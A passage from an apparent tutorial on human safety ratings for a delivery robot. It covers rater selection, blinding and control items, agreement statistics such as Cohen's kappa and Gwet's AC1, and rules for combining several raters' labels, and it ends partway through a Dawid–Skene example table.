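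Raters of robots, unlike raters of phone agents, should also record whether the robot was moving, waiting for a reason or stuck. They should judge safety separately, because standing still can be safe or dangerous. A delivery robot may be right to stop while a wheelchair passes, but if it stops on a ramp, it may force the wheelchair into the road. *RealGUINoise* (2026), also on software agents, similarly tells annotators to mark a run unsafe for any listed unsafe action, whether or not the agent finished its task.

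### Who should judge

The right raters depend on what the score is meant to measure. Experts are the natural choice for physical risk, though the disagreement among mental-health experts described earlier is a reason to consult more than one. For many questions, practice with examples may matter more than credentials. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, people outside research gave noisier labels than a trained annotator, but so did two of the researchers at first. The study concludes that annotators need calibrated examples of the intended safety standard but don't need to know how the evaluation method works.

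Crowds are useful for finding out what many people think, but they need screening, which changes whose opinion the score represents. Helou and colleagues accepted only workers with more than 3,000 approved tasks, an approval rate of at least 97% and over 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America. The workers also had to pass a test on easy pairs. These conditions keep out careless workers, but the driving requirement also excludes people who only walk or cycle, and they are the most likely to be hurt when a car passes too close.

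Bystanders and other affected people can notice things that drivers and engineers miss. A person who uses a wheelchair knows which gap on a pavement is too narrow, and a person with a guide dog may know how the dog reacts to a robot. But it matters whether they are asked about themselves or about others. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) asked 637 people of varied age, gender and ethnicity how harmful they found AI-generated images, and how harmful others would find them. People consistently rated the harm to others higher, by amounts that varied between demographic groups. If this carries over to robots, "Would you have felt safe there?" and "Was the pedestrian safe?" will produce different scores.

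Developers are the least suitable raters of their own robot because they are hoping for a particular result. In its example comparison of two robot programs, *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) used an evaluator who had not helped collect data or train the programs and didn't know which program was running.

### Practice, independence and blinding

Before the main labelling, raters should practise on the same clips and discuss where their ratings differ. *RoboGaze*'s seven annotators trained on the rubric for four hours before their practice clips. *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* held no such session, and takes the wide spread of one rater's scores as a sign that it would have helped.

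Raters must stop discussing items when the real labelling begins. If one rater hears another's answer and copies it, the second rating adds no information. The two raters in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* discussed 36 practice items, rated 528 items separately, and then settled 100 of them together. Whoever runs the project should keep the separate answers after such a discussion. *RoboLineage* (2026) recorded two experts' labels before they reached a consensus, so it could report that they agreed on the outcome of 97.0% of 500 robot runs.

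Hiding which system produced a run can take some work. It was unusually difficult in *SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026), where annotators scored both real robot videos and imitations generated by an AI model. The researchers gave all the videos the same resolution, mixed them in random order and removed the source from file names and metadata. They also didn't tell annotators what share of the videos was real, so nobody could guess by keeping count. Visible flaws in the generated videos may still have given some away. The study is a useful model for blinding but provides no evidence on safety, because its three separate yes-or-no questions asked whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the object and placed it correctly.

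Blinding raters matters most when the researchers hope for a particular result. *PROVE* (2026) introduces an automatic check of whether a robot completed its task. Annotators reviewed 8,677 runs on which the new check and an older one disagreed. They saw neither check's result, and they agreed with the new check in 95.4% of the runs. This figure would be much weaker evidence for the new check if the annotators had known which result came from it.

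### Control items

Organisers check consistency with control items, which they give to many raters or twice to the same rater. Ten repeats per person, as in *FARPLS*, are enough to compare groups but too few to judge an individual, because a rater who repeats their answer 80% of the time in the long run can score anywhere from 6 to 10 out of 10.

Repeated segments also fail to catch a rater who presses "acceptable" every time without watching. Suppose the delivery robot's raters make independent errors each time they see a segment. A rater then gives the same answer twice with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 on a good segment and 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58 on a bad one. If 5% of segments are bad, these raters average about 89% consistency, while the rater who always presses "acceptable" scores 100%.

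The operator therefore also needs clips with a known answer, including many clear near misses. A rater who marks every clip acceptable will get all the near misses wrong. The operator must exclude these clips when calculating the acceptable fraction, since danger is far more common in them than in ordinary operation.

### Tight or loose instructions

The available figures suggest that detailed rules make raters agree more. In *PROVE*, two annotators used a fixed rubric to judge whether a robot had physically completed its task, and they agreed on 95.4% of 1,000 runs. In *R2S-Eval*, three annotators weighed smoothness, continuity, force and task completion to decide which robot was better. All three agreed on about 79% of pairs, which works out at about 86% agreement between any two of them. The videos and questions also differed, so the rubric may not account for the whole gap. Still, if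 raters apply different standards without anyone knowing, a change of raters can be mistaken for a change in the robot's behaviour.

A drawback of detailed rules is that agreement among raters may show only that they followed the rules. Wang and colleagues read 5,372 comments from their raters and found fear, disgust and worries about context that the official harm categories did not cover. The guidelines influenced both which images raters flagged and the moral reasons they gave. If a form covers only contact, a rater who finds a robot's approach menacing has no way to report it.

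Very tight rules have a further drawback for robots. Raters told to reject every pass closer than one metre would agree very closely, but they would only be measuring distance, which a sensor can do. The operator should define the terms, specify which facts count and explain how to treat a few borderline cases, then leave the remaining judgement to the raters. A short written reason for each objection helps show whether two raters saw different things or valued them differently. Writing reasons may also make raters more careful. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), which compares robot control programs by human preference, reports more accurate annotations when evaluators had to explain their choices.

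### A protocol for the delivery robot

The operator wants a score for physical risk, so three trained raters judge all 1,000 segments. A panel of pavement users judges a smaller set, and the operator reports the panel's answers separately.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Safety question | "Did the robot put anyone at undue risk of harm in this segment?" No (acceptable), yes (unacceptable) or cannot tell. |
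| If yes | Grade the severity from 1 (minor injury possible) to 3 (life-threatening injury possible), and give the reason in one sentence. |
| Activity question | "What was the robot doing?" Moving, waiting for a reason, or stuck. |
| Borderline examples | Passing a standing adult at walking pace with 60 cm to spare is acceptable. Passing a toddler at the same speed and distance is not. Stopping to let a wheelchair through is acceptable. Stopping across a ramp so that the wheelchair has to use the road is not. |
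| Raters | Three people who did not work on the robot and have no stake in the result. |
| Practice | All three label the same 40 clips from other runs, compare answers and clarify the rules. The rules then stay fixed. |
| Independence | Raters do not discuss segments or see each other's answers until all three have finished. |
| Blinding and order | File names do not reveal the software version. Each rater gets a different random order. |
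| Control items | Each rater sees 30 repeated segments, half of them ones they flagged before, and 30 clips with a known answer, half of them clear near misses. |
| Pavement panel | Thirty people, including wheelchair users and parents of small children, judge 60 segments and answer "Would you have felt safe there?" |
| Reporting | Publish the shares of "cannot tell" and "stuck" next to the acceptable fraction. |

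The control items add 25 minutes of viewing per rater, bringing the total to nearly seven and a half hours. Some *FARPLS* participants tired within a quarter of an hour, so the operator should spread the viewing over several days, with frequent breaks.

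## How is agreement between raters measured?

Before combining the three raters' answers, the operator can check how closely they match. The simplest check is raw agreement, the share of segments on which two raters gave the same answer. But most of the delivery robot's segments are fine, so two people who press "acceptable" nearly every time will agree on most of them, regardless of what they notice. Several coefficients are designed to correct for this, but two of the best known give 0.27 and 0.87 for the same pair of raters.

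### Raw agreement and kappa

Take two of the operator's raters, A and B. Of the 50 bad segments, both flag 0.70 × 0.70 × 50 = 24.5 on average. Of the 950 good ones, both flag 0.05 × 0.05 × 950 = 2.4. The same arithmetic for the other outcomes gives this table:

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 26.9 | 55.6 | 82.5 |
| A passes | 55.6 | 861.9 | 917.5 |
| Total | 82.5 | 917.5 | 1,000 |

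Raw agreement, written Po, is (26.9 + 861.9) / 1,000 = 0.89.

Now suppose A and B each still flag 8.25% of segments but pick them at random. They would both flag 0.0825² = 0.7% of segments and both pass 0.9175² = 84.2%, so they would agree on about 85% by chance. This is the expected agreement, Pe. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that it could have been:

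κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.8888 − 0.8486) / (1 − 0.8486) = 0.27

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

The operator can also calculate agreement separately for each answer. For flags, this is twice the number of segments both raters flagged, divided by the total number of flags from A and B: 2 × 26.9 / (82.5 + 82.5) = 0.33. So when A flags a segment, B also flags it only about a third of the time. The same calculation for passes gives 0.94.

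High raw agreement can go with a high kappa when each of the possible answers is used often. Tang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.781 for two experts who sorted phone agents' actions into three classes, even though the experts' raw agreement, 86.1%, was slightly lower than that of A and B. That kappa implies an expected agreement of only about 37%. On 40 borderline outputs, raw agreement was 85.0% and kappa was 0.748.

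### Coefficients for other kinds of ratings

| Ratings | Usual choice |
|---|---|
| Yes or no, two raters | Cohen's kappa |
| Yes or no, three or more raters | Fleiss' kappa |
| Ordered grades, two raters | Weighted kappa |
| Slider or other continuous scale | Intraclass correlation |
| Any of these, with answers missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Yes or no, with one answer very common | Gwet's AC1, though statisticians dispute this |

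**Weighted kappa** gives partial credit when two raters' answers are close but not identical. *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* (Vanbelle, 2017) writes it as 1 minus the ratio of the average distance between the two raters' answers to the average distance expected by chance. Linear weights define distance as the number of grades between the answers. Quadratic weights square that number, so large disagreements count for much more.

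Suppose A and B grade the severity of 60 segments from 1 to 3. Each uses every grade 20 times, and they agree on 40 segments. The coefficient then depends on how far apart they are on the other 20:

| The 20 disagreements | Unweighted kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All one grade apart | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| All between grades 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

An operator who tries all the weights and publishes the best result can make agreement look better than it is. The plan should specify the weights before anyone sees the ratings.

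**The intraclass correlation** is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between segments. In large samples, quadratic weighted kappa comes to nearly the same value. If V stands for variance, one common version is

ICC = V(segments) / (V(segments) + V(raters) + V(error))

where V(raters) reflects that some raters are harsher than others throughout. With variances of 300, 50 and 150, the ICC is 0.60. Some analysts leave out V(raters), which raises it to 0.67. That's reasonable if they only want to rank the segments, but a harsh rater lowers the acceptable fraction, so the operator should keep the term in.

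**Fleiss' kappa** extends the idea to three or more raters. *Bayesian Joint Modeling of Interrater and Intrarater Reliability with Multilevel Data* (2024) describes the calculation, which starts with the share of rater pairs who agree on each segment. With three raters, this share is 1 if they are unanimous and 1/3 if they split two to one. Po is the average share over all segments, and Pe = f² + (1 − f)², where f is the share of all ratings that are flags. The delivery robot's three raters would be unanimous on about 833 segments and split on 167, so Po = (833 + 167/3) / 1,000 = 0.89. Fleiss' kappa is again 0.27, because the third rater makes errors at the same rates as A and B. Each segment needs the same number of ratings, but different people can rate different segments.

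**Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement. It handles missing answers by comparing only the pairs of ratings that exist, and the analyst can choose a distance measure that suits yes-or-no, graded or continuous answers. For complete yes-or-no ratings of a large set, such as 1,000 segments, it almost equals Fleiss' kappa. The delivery robot's operator could treat "cannot tell" as missing, but a segment with only one remaining answer then drops out of the calculation. If the hardest segments get the most "cannot tell" answers, alpha will be higher than it should be.

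**Gwet's AC1** has the same form as kappa but calculates expected agreement differently, as Pe = 2f(1 − f). For A and B, AC1 is (0.8888 − 0.1514) / (1 − 0.1514) = 0.87. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes AC2, a weighted version for ordered grades.

### Why kappa and AC1 disagree about rare events

Suppose A and B now judge 1,000 segments, half of them bad, perhaps because the operator picked the recordings from a dangerous junction. The raters' sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

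| | 5% of segments bad | 50% of segments bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 27 | 246 |
| Only one flags | 111 | 258 |
| Neither flags | 862 | 496 |
| Raw agreement | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Expected agreement for kappa | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Kappa | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Expected agreement for AC1 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| AC1 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Agreement on flags | 0.33 | 0.66 |

Raw agreement falls because A and B agree on 90.5% of good segments but only 58% of bad ones, and the second set contains more bad segments. AC1 falls more than raw agreement because its expected agreement also rises, from 0.15 to 0.47.

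Kappa rises for a reason that is easier to see in another form. If two raters have the same sensitivity and specificity and make independent errors, then

κ = P(1 − P)(sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / (f(1 − f))

where P is prevalence and f is the share of segments that each rater flags. The top line is the variation in flags that comes from real differences between good and bad segments. The bottom line is all the variation in one rater's flags. At 5% prevalence these are 0.020 and 0.076, so most of the variation is error, much of it false alarms on the 950 good segments. At 50% they are 0.106 and 0.234. The raters are no more skilled, but there are more real differences for them to find.

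Two raters can agree on nearly everything and still get a very low Cohen's kappa. *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing this paradox in 1990.

The best-known remedy is the AC1 coefficient from Gwet (2008), *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. In his example, two raters decide whether a trait is present in each of 125 people. Both say yes for 118 of them, and they disagree on the other seven. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi, the two-rater version of Fleiss' kappa, is −0.03, which Gwet considers absurd for raters who agree so often. AC1 for the same ratings is 0.94.

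Gwet argues that kappa exaggerates how much agreement is due to chance. In his model, a rater either knows the right answer or guesses, and only guesses can produce agreement by chance. A guess between two answers matches the other rater's answer half the time. Guesses can't be observed, so Gwet estimates their frequency from how evenly the answers divide. If nearly all the answers are yes, he infers that raters seldom guess. He estimates the share of items on which at least one rater guesses as 4f(1 − f), where f is the share of yes answers. Half of that is the expected chance agreement in his coefficient, AC1.

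Gwet simulated ratings with a prevalence of 95%, in which each rater guessed on 5% of items. Kappa was on average 32% to 39% below the "true" reliability, while AC1 was less than 1% below it.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, criticise these simulations. Gwet defined the true reliability with the same model he used to derive AC1, so AC1 would be expected to come closest. The model also doesn't fit the delivery robot's raters. It assumes that a rater either knows the answer or guesses, which would make errors equally frequent on good and bad items, but A and B miss 30% of bad segments and wrongly flag only 5% of good ones.

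They object mainly to the formula. If two raters answer independently and each says yes to a fraction f of items, 2f(1 − f) is the probability that they *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and it can be high even when the raters agree no more often than chance. In one of their examples, each rater says yes to 90% of items and they agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at that rate. AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

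With the delivery robot, too, an operator who looked only at AC1 could hardly tell raters who watched the clips from raters who flagged segments at random. If A and B each flagged 8.25% of segments at random, AC1 would be 0.82, kappa would be 0, and agreement on flags would be 0.08. With their actual ratings, AC1 is 0.87, kappa is 0.27, and agreement on flags is 0.33.

Gwet's own example has this weakness too. The two raters gave seven "no" answers between them, but never both for the same person. If "no" meant that a robot had endangered someone, they would have agreed on none of the dangerous cases. I think the negative coefficient describes those raters better than 0.94 does, at least if the rare answer matters. Vanbelle also prefers kappa to raw agreement when prevalence is low, because raw agreement can be high even if raters cannot tell the items apart.

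Kappa depends on how common bad segments are, so a low kappa doesn't show that raters are careless. Suppose two raters each judge 95% of bad segments and 95% of good segments correctly. They agree on 90.5% of segments however common bad ones are, but their kappa falls from 0.81 when half the segments are bad to 0.45 when 5% are. Comparing kappas from a quiet pavement and a dangerous junction is therefore a poor way to tell which team of raters was better.

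Kappa can also rise when two raters differ more in how often they flag segments. In the delivery robot's table, the 111 disagreements are split evenly between segments only A flagged and segments only B flagged. If A had flagged all 111 and B none of them, A's total would be about 138 segments and B's 27. Raw agreement would still be 0.89, but kappa would rise to just under 0.30.

### What "substantial" agreement means

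Many papers describe kappa in words, most often those that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | – |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | Very good |

The second set of words is Altman's slight adaptation of the first, as given in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, which prefers it because "almost perfect" sounds too good to be true. The page also warns that neither set helps much in interpreting a result clinically. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their limits were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

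On this scale, agreement between A and B is "fair" at 5% prevalence and "moderate" at 50%. If the same labels were applied to AC1, their agreement at 5% would be "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke object in particular to using the labels for AC1, because AC1 is nearly always higher than kappa on the same ratings. They report that *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a study of personality-disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, used them this way, as did many later papers.

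The level of agreement needed depends on what the ratings are for. A kappa of 0.27 may be tolerable if the operator wants a rough average over many segments, but it would be alarming if one rater's answer decided whether a robot could go back on the street.

### Agreement with others and with oneself

Bachiller, Rodriguez-Criado and colleagues (2021), in *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation*, measured both kinds of agreement. They showed raters 4-second simulated clips of a robot moving through a room and asked them to judge the last second. Raters scored two statements from 0 (unacceptable) to 100 (perfect). The first was that the robot did not disturb anyone, and the second was that it also moved efficiently towards its goal.

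Six raters produced 13,406 scored samples, and the researchers analysed the consistency of four of the six. Each pair of raters scored at least 609 of the same samples, and each rater scored 200 samples twice. The researchers measured agreement with linearly weighted kappa, so two scores 20 points apart received 80% of the credit given for an exact match.

| | No disturbance | Efficient, no disturbance |
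|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Raters 1 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Raters 1 and 4 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Raters 2 and 3 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Raters 2 and 4 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Raters 3 and 4 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Rater 1, repeated | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Rater 2, repeated | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Rater 3, repeated | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Rater 4, repeated | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Rater 4 agreed with the other raters much less than they agreed with each other, but was almost as consistent as they were when rating repeated samples. This suggests that rater 4 was applying a stable personal standard rather than being careless. Without the repeated samples, rater 4 could easily have seemed careless.

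Agreement was generally lower for the second statement. Average agreement between raters fell from 0.70 to 0.66, while raters' agreement with themselves fell further, from 0.85 to about 0.74. Bachiller and colleagues suggest that people may differ over how a robot should move to reach its goal efficiently, but such differences would not lower raters' agreement with themselves. People also seem to have found the second statement harder to answer the same way twice, perhaps because it combined two questions. For raters 1 to 3, agreement with each other on this statement was nearly as high as agreement with themselves, so differences of opinion can explain little of their disagreement.

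How consistently raters repeat their own judgements gives a rough idea, though not a strict upper limit, of how much they will agree with each other, since two people are unlikely to match closely if neither can repeat their own answers. Raters may remember a clip and repeat what they said, so it helps to wait before asking them again. In a medical study that Vanbelle analyses, two students judged 40 images of patients swallowing and judged them again two weeks later.

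For the delivery robot, we assumed that raters make fresh errors each time, so a rater who judged all 1,000 segments twice would also have a kappa of 0.27 with themselves. In that case, improving the video would help the operator more than discussing standards. If a rater instead had a kappa of 0.80 with themselves and 0.27 with the others, a discussion might help a lot.

A kappa calculated from the 30 repeated segments in the operator's protocol isn't comparable with the kappa of 0.27, because the rater had already flagged half of those segments, a much higher proportion than in the full set. For a fair comparison, the operator needs the other raters' answers to the same 30 segments.

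### Putting an interval on kappa

A kappa from a limited number of segments is only an estimate. The standard formulas for its uncertainty assume that segments are independent, but segments from the same trajectory share a street, a time of day and often the same pedestrians. Resampling whole trajectories keeps these similarities intact. Kang, Qaqish and colleagues (2013), in *Kappa statistic for the clustered dichotomous responses from physicians and patients*, describe the procedure for doctors and their patients. For the delivery robot, it would go as follows:

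1. Draw 100 trajectories at random from the 100 recorded ones, putting each back after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all 10 segments of every trajectory drawn, with the ratings of both A and B.
3. Calculate kappa for this new set of 1,000 segments.
4. Repeat the first three steps 1,000 times.
5. Sort the 1,000 kappas and cut off the lowest 25 and the highest 25. The remaining range is an approximate 95% interval.

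*Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023) advises against resampling the members of each chosen group (here, the segments of each chosen trajectory) when estimating how alike members of a group are. Resampling can put the same member in a group twice, which makes the group look more uniform than it is, especially if the group is small.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 25 doctors, 20 patients per doctor and a true kappa of 0.8. The 95% intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true value only 87.7% of the time. Resampling doctors raised this to 94.7%. The method did worse than the simple formula when there were very few doctors with few patients each and the grouping was weak. Resampling also doesn't always widen the interval. In their real data, from 24 doctors and 157 patients, it gave a smaller standard error for two of the three topics.

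If the delivery robot's 1,000 segments were independent, the 95% interval around the kappa of 0.27 would run from about 0.17 to 0.36. The interval is this wide because kappa depends heavily on the segments that both A and B flag, and there are only 27 of those. If all 10 segments of a trajectory always received the same pair of answers, the operator would have only 100 independent observations, and the interval would run from −0.04 to 0.57. The correct width is probably somewhere between these two.

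Small studies have much wider intervals. *sklarsomega* (2018) analyses a textbook example in which four people sorted 12 items into five categories, with seven answers missing. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 1.00, which ranges from "fair" to "almost perfect" agreement.

Resampling trajectories shows how kappa might change with different recordings, but not with different raters. Changing the raters can make a large difference. For the first statement, Bachiller and colleagues found a kappa of 0.85 for one pair of raters and 0.56 for another.

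### What causes high or low agreement

Raters can agree because they make the same errors. Suppose A and B missed the same 15 bad segments and wrongly flagged the same 48 good ones. Their kappa would be 1, even though each missed 30% of the bad segments. Only a comparison with outside evidence, such as contact-sensor data or footage from a second camera, would reveal the errors.

Comparing two raters' labels doesn't reveal all their errors, even when those errors are independent. About 4 or 5 of the 862 segments that both A and B passed are truly unacceptable. Of the 111 that only one rater flagged, about 90 are false alarms and 21 are real problems that the other rater missed. The operator of a real robot would see the totals of 862 and 111, but not how many segments in each group are truly unacceptable.

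Low agreement has several possible causes, and they call for different remedies:

- **Vague rules.** Raters describe the same event in the same way but disagree about whether it counts. The operator can add a borderline example to the instructions for the next round.
- **Poor video.** Raters describe different events, answer "cannot tell" often and fail to repeat their own answers. Clips that are too long may have a similar effect, since *RoboGaze*'s annotators agreed less on longer ones.
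- **Different values.** Each rater is consistent, and one of them flags many more segments than another. Stricter instructions would raise agreement here only by overruling somebody's view of acceptable risk.

Dropping the segments that raters disagree on would raise every agreement coefficient, but it would also remove many of the near misses that the operator most needs to examine.

### What to report

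The full table of answers matters most, because readers can calculate any two-rater coefficient from it. The delivery robot's operator could publish the following for each pair of raters, with Fleiss' kappa for all three:

| Item | Raters A and B |
|---|---|
| Unit | 1,000 segments, rated separately, before any discussion |
| Full table | Both flagged 27, only one flagged 111 (half by each rater), neither flagged 862 |
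| Agreement on each answer | 0.33 for flags, 0.94 for passes |
| Coefficient, chosen in advance | Cohen's kappa, 0.27 |
| Interval | 95%, from 1,000 resamples of whole trajectories |

Reports of agreement should state whether the unit is the segment or the whole trajectory, because agreement can differ a great deal between the two. If rater A flags only the second segment of a run and rater B flags only the ninth, they disagree on both segments but agree that the run contained a problem. Vanbelle warns that calculating agreement only after summarising the ratings hides such disagreements, and that agreement at one level doesn't predict agreement at the other.

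## How should several raters' labels for one segment be combined?

The delivery robot's three raters give the same answer on about 833 of the 1,000 segments. On the other 167, they disagree about whether there was a danger, so the verdict depends on the operator's rule for combining answers.

### Counting flags

The simplest rules count how many of the three raters flagged a segment. The "any flag" rule requires one flag, the majority rule two, and the unanimity rule three. If each rater flags a bad segment with probability 0.70 and errors are independent, the majority rule flags a bad segment with probability 3 × 0.70² × 0.30 + 0.70³ = 0.784. If each rater flags a good segment with probability 0.05, the majority rule's false-alarm rate is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007.

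| Rule | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Bad segments missed | False alarms | Reported as acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater alone | 0.700 | 0.050 | 15.0 | 47.5 | 91.8% |
| Any flag | 0.973 | 0.143 | 1.4 | 135.5 | 81.6% |
| Majority | 0.784 | 0.007 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 95.4% |
| Unanimous | 0.343 | 0.0001 | 32.9 | 0.1 | 98.3% |

The same 3,000 ratings of the same robot can therefore give any of the last three figures, and the true figure is 95%. The majority vote comes closest, but partly by luck, because it misses about 11 of the 50 dangerous segments and wrongly flags about 7 safe ones, and these errors nearly cancel in the total. An engineer who uses the flagged segments to fix the robot would still not see the missed ones.

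The cancellation also depends on how common bad segments are. For a robot with 20% bad segments, the same raters and majority rule would give 83.7% acceptable instead of 80%. For a robot with 1% bad segments, they would give 98.5% instead of 99%. Majority voting would therefore overrate the more dangerous robot and slightly underrate the safer one.

Averaging avoids a cut-off, but it doesn't remove errors in the same way. The average share of "acceptable" answers is 91.8% whether there are one, three or 300 equally skilled raters. Extra raters make the average less variable but don't move it towards 95%.

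Combining severity grades can also hide a serious incident. The average is 1 if three raters each give a segment a 1, but also if two raters see no fault and give it a 0 while the third gives it a 3 because the robot nearly hit a toddler. The median is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it doesn't reflect the near miss at all. An operator who averages grades should at least list every segment that any rater graded 3.

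### Adjudication

Adjudication sends disputed segments to a further rater. In the form that needs the fewest ratings, A and B judge every segment and C judges only those on which they disagree. This produces the same verdicts as a majority of three, because C's answer can't change the result when A and B agree. The operator would need about 2,111 ratings instead of 3,000, but wouldn't learn how often C would have objected to a segment that A and B passed.

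A more skilled adjudicator reduces errors further. Suppose a senior rater with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 settles all 167 split segments. The final verdicts would contain 4.5 missed bad segments and 1.5 false alarms. About 1.4 of those misses are segments that all three raters passed, so the senior rater never sees them.

Some projects settle disputes by discussion instead. In Europe, two radiologists commonly read each mammogram separately, then discuss the ones they disagree on. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, argue for a fixed voting rule because discussion takes specialists' time and can lead to groupthink, but their data did not let them compare voting and discussion directly. For the delivery robot, one advantage of discussion over a vote is that a rater can point to the second at which the wheel touched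 someone's foot.

The rule for combining labels should also cover "cannot tell". If one rater flags a segment, one passes it and one cannot tell, a rule that requires two flags would pass it. Such segments should go to the adjudicator instead, preferably with a better view than the raters had.

### What a missed hazard costs

The number of flags shows how likely a segment is to be truly unacceptable.

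| Flags | Segments | Truly unacceptable | Chance that a segment is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 815.9 | 1.4 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 138.1 | 9.5 | 6.8% |
| 2 | 28.8 | 22.1 | 76.5% |
| 3 | 17.3 | 17.2 | 99.3% |

Changing from the majority rule to "any flag" catches 9.45 more hazards and adds 128.6 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a missed hazard does more than about 13.6 times as much harm as a false alarm (128.6 / 9.45). Changing from majority to unanimity is worthwhile only if a false alarm does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a missed hazard.

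An operator can easily have two values of C, one for finding faults and one for the published fraction. When engineers are looking for faults, a false alarm takes a minute of somebody's time, while a miss may lead to an injury. "Any flag" suits this purpose because the engineers would watch 184 clips, lasting 77 minutes in total, and see nearly 49 of the 50 hazards. The same rule would be a poor choice for the published fraction, because 135 of those clips show nothing wrong. The operator can use a different rule for each purpose, as long as the operator reports which one produced the published figure.

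If misses and false alarms are equally serious, the best rule is the one that makes the fewest errors. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) work out in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* how much rater error a majority vote can tolerate, for a given mix of classes, before another rule does better. For the delivery robot's raters, majority voting is best when between about 1.6% and 42% of segments are bad. Below 1.6%, a segment flagged by two raters is still more likely to be safe than hazardous.

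Adding raters doesn't always make a majority vote more accurate. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) shows that a large group can reduce both false alarms and misses only if the quorum, the share of raters who must flag an item, lies between the individual false-alarm rate and the individual sensitivity. Here those limits are 0.05 and 0.70, so a majority vote's quorum of one half falls between them.

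If raters are reluctant to complain, and each flags 40% of bad segments and 2% of good ones, a majority vote among three would catch only 35% of bad segments, fewer than one rater alone. A majority vote among nine would catch 27%. Requiring only three flags out of nine would catch 77% and wrongly flag fewer than one good segment in a thousand.

Marshall and colleagues recommend low quorums when hazards are rare or false alarms have serious consequences. In their analysis, individuals have already adjusted to the consequences of errors and seldom flag anything, so the group has to compensate. The arithmetic with C doesn't assume this adjustment, so it calls for more flags when false alarms are more serious. An operator should therefore measure how cautious the raters are before choosing a quorum.

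Wolf and colleagues tested voting rules on real judgements, using 16,813 readings by 101 radiologists of 182 mammograms from patients whose cancer status was known. On average, a radiologist recalled 76.2% of patients with cancer and 33.6% of those without. The researchers drew random groups of up to 15 radiologists and applied a majority rule, a quorum set halfway between those two rates, and a quorum with votes weighted by past performance. Under each rule, groups beat their best member. The weighted quorum was slightly more accurate than the plain one, which was more accurate than the majority rule. Gains levelled off at about nine radiologists.

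### Weighting raters by skill

Wolf and colleagues weighted each radiologist's vote by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the radiologist's accuracy, so more accurate radiologists counted for more. Weighting by overall accuracy is risky when hazards are rare. Each of the delivery robot's raters is right on 93.75% of segments, but someone who always presses "acceptable" is right on 95% and would get a larger weight.

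Weighting flags and passes separately works better. Before anyone watches a segment, the odds that it is bad are 50 to 950, or 0.053. A flag from rater A multiplies the odds by 0.70 / 0.05 = 14, and a pass multiplies them by 0.30 / 0.95 = 0.32. Two flags and a pass bring the odds to 3.26, which is the 76.5% probability in the table above.

If C were a better rater, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, C's flag would multiply the odds that a segment is bad by 90, and C's pass would multiply them by 0.10. If A and B flagged a segment and C passed it, the chance that it is bad would be 51%, so two ordinary raters would barely outvote one good one. If only C flagged it, the chance would be 32%.

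### The Dawid–Skene model

These weights require error rates, but the operator of a real robot doesn't know which segments are truly bad. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates and the true labels together. They applied the method to patient records in which several observers might have made mistakes.

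*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) describes the model as a two-step process that could have produced the ratings. First, each item receives a hidden true label, which is "bad" with probability equal to the prevalence of bad items. Each rater then answers at random, with probabilities that come from the rater's own error table and depend only on the true label. For yes-or-no answers, the table contains just the rater's sensitivity and specificity.

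To run this backwards from the ratings, the analyst alternates between two estimates:

1. Start with a guess for each segment, such as the share of raters who flagged it.
2. Treat the guesses as the truth, and calculate the prevalence and each rater's error table from them.
3. Use those error tables to recalculate the chance that each segment is bad.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

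Here is one round for ten segments:

| Segment | A | B | C | Starting guess | After one round |
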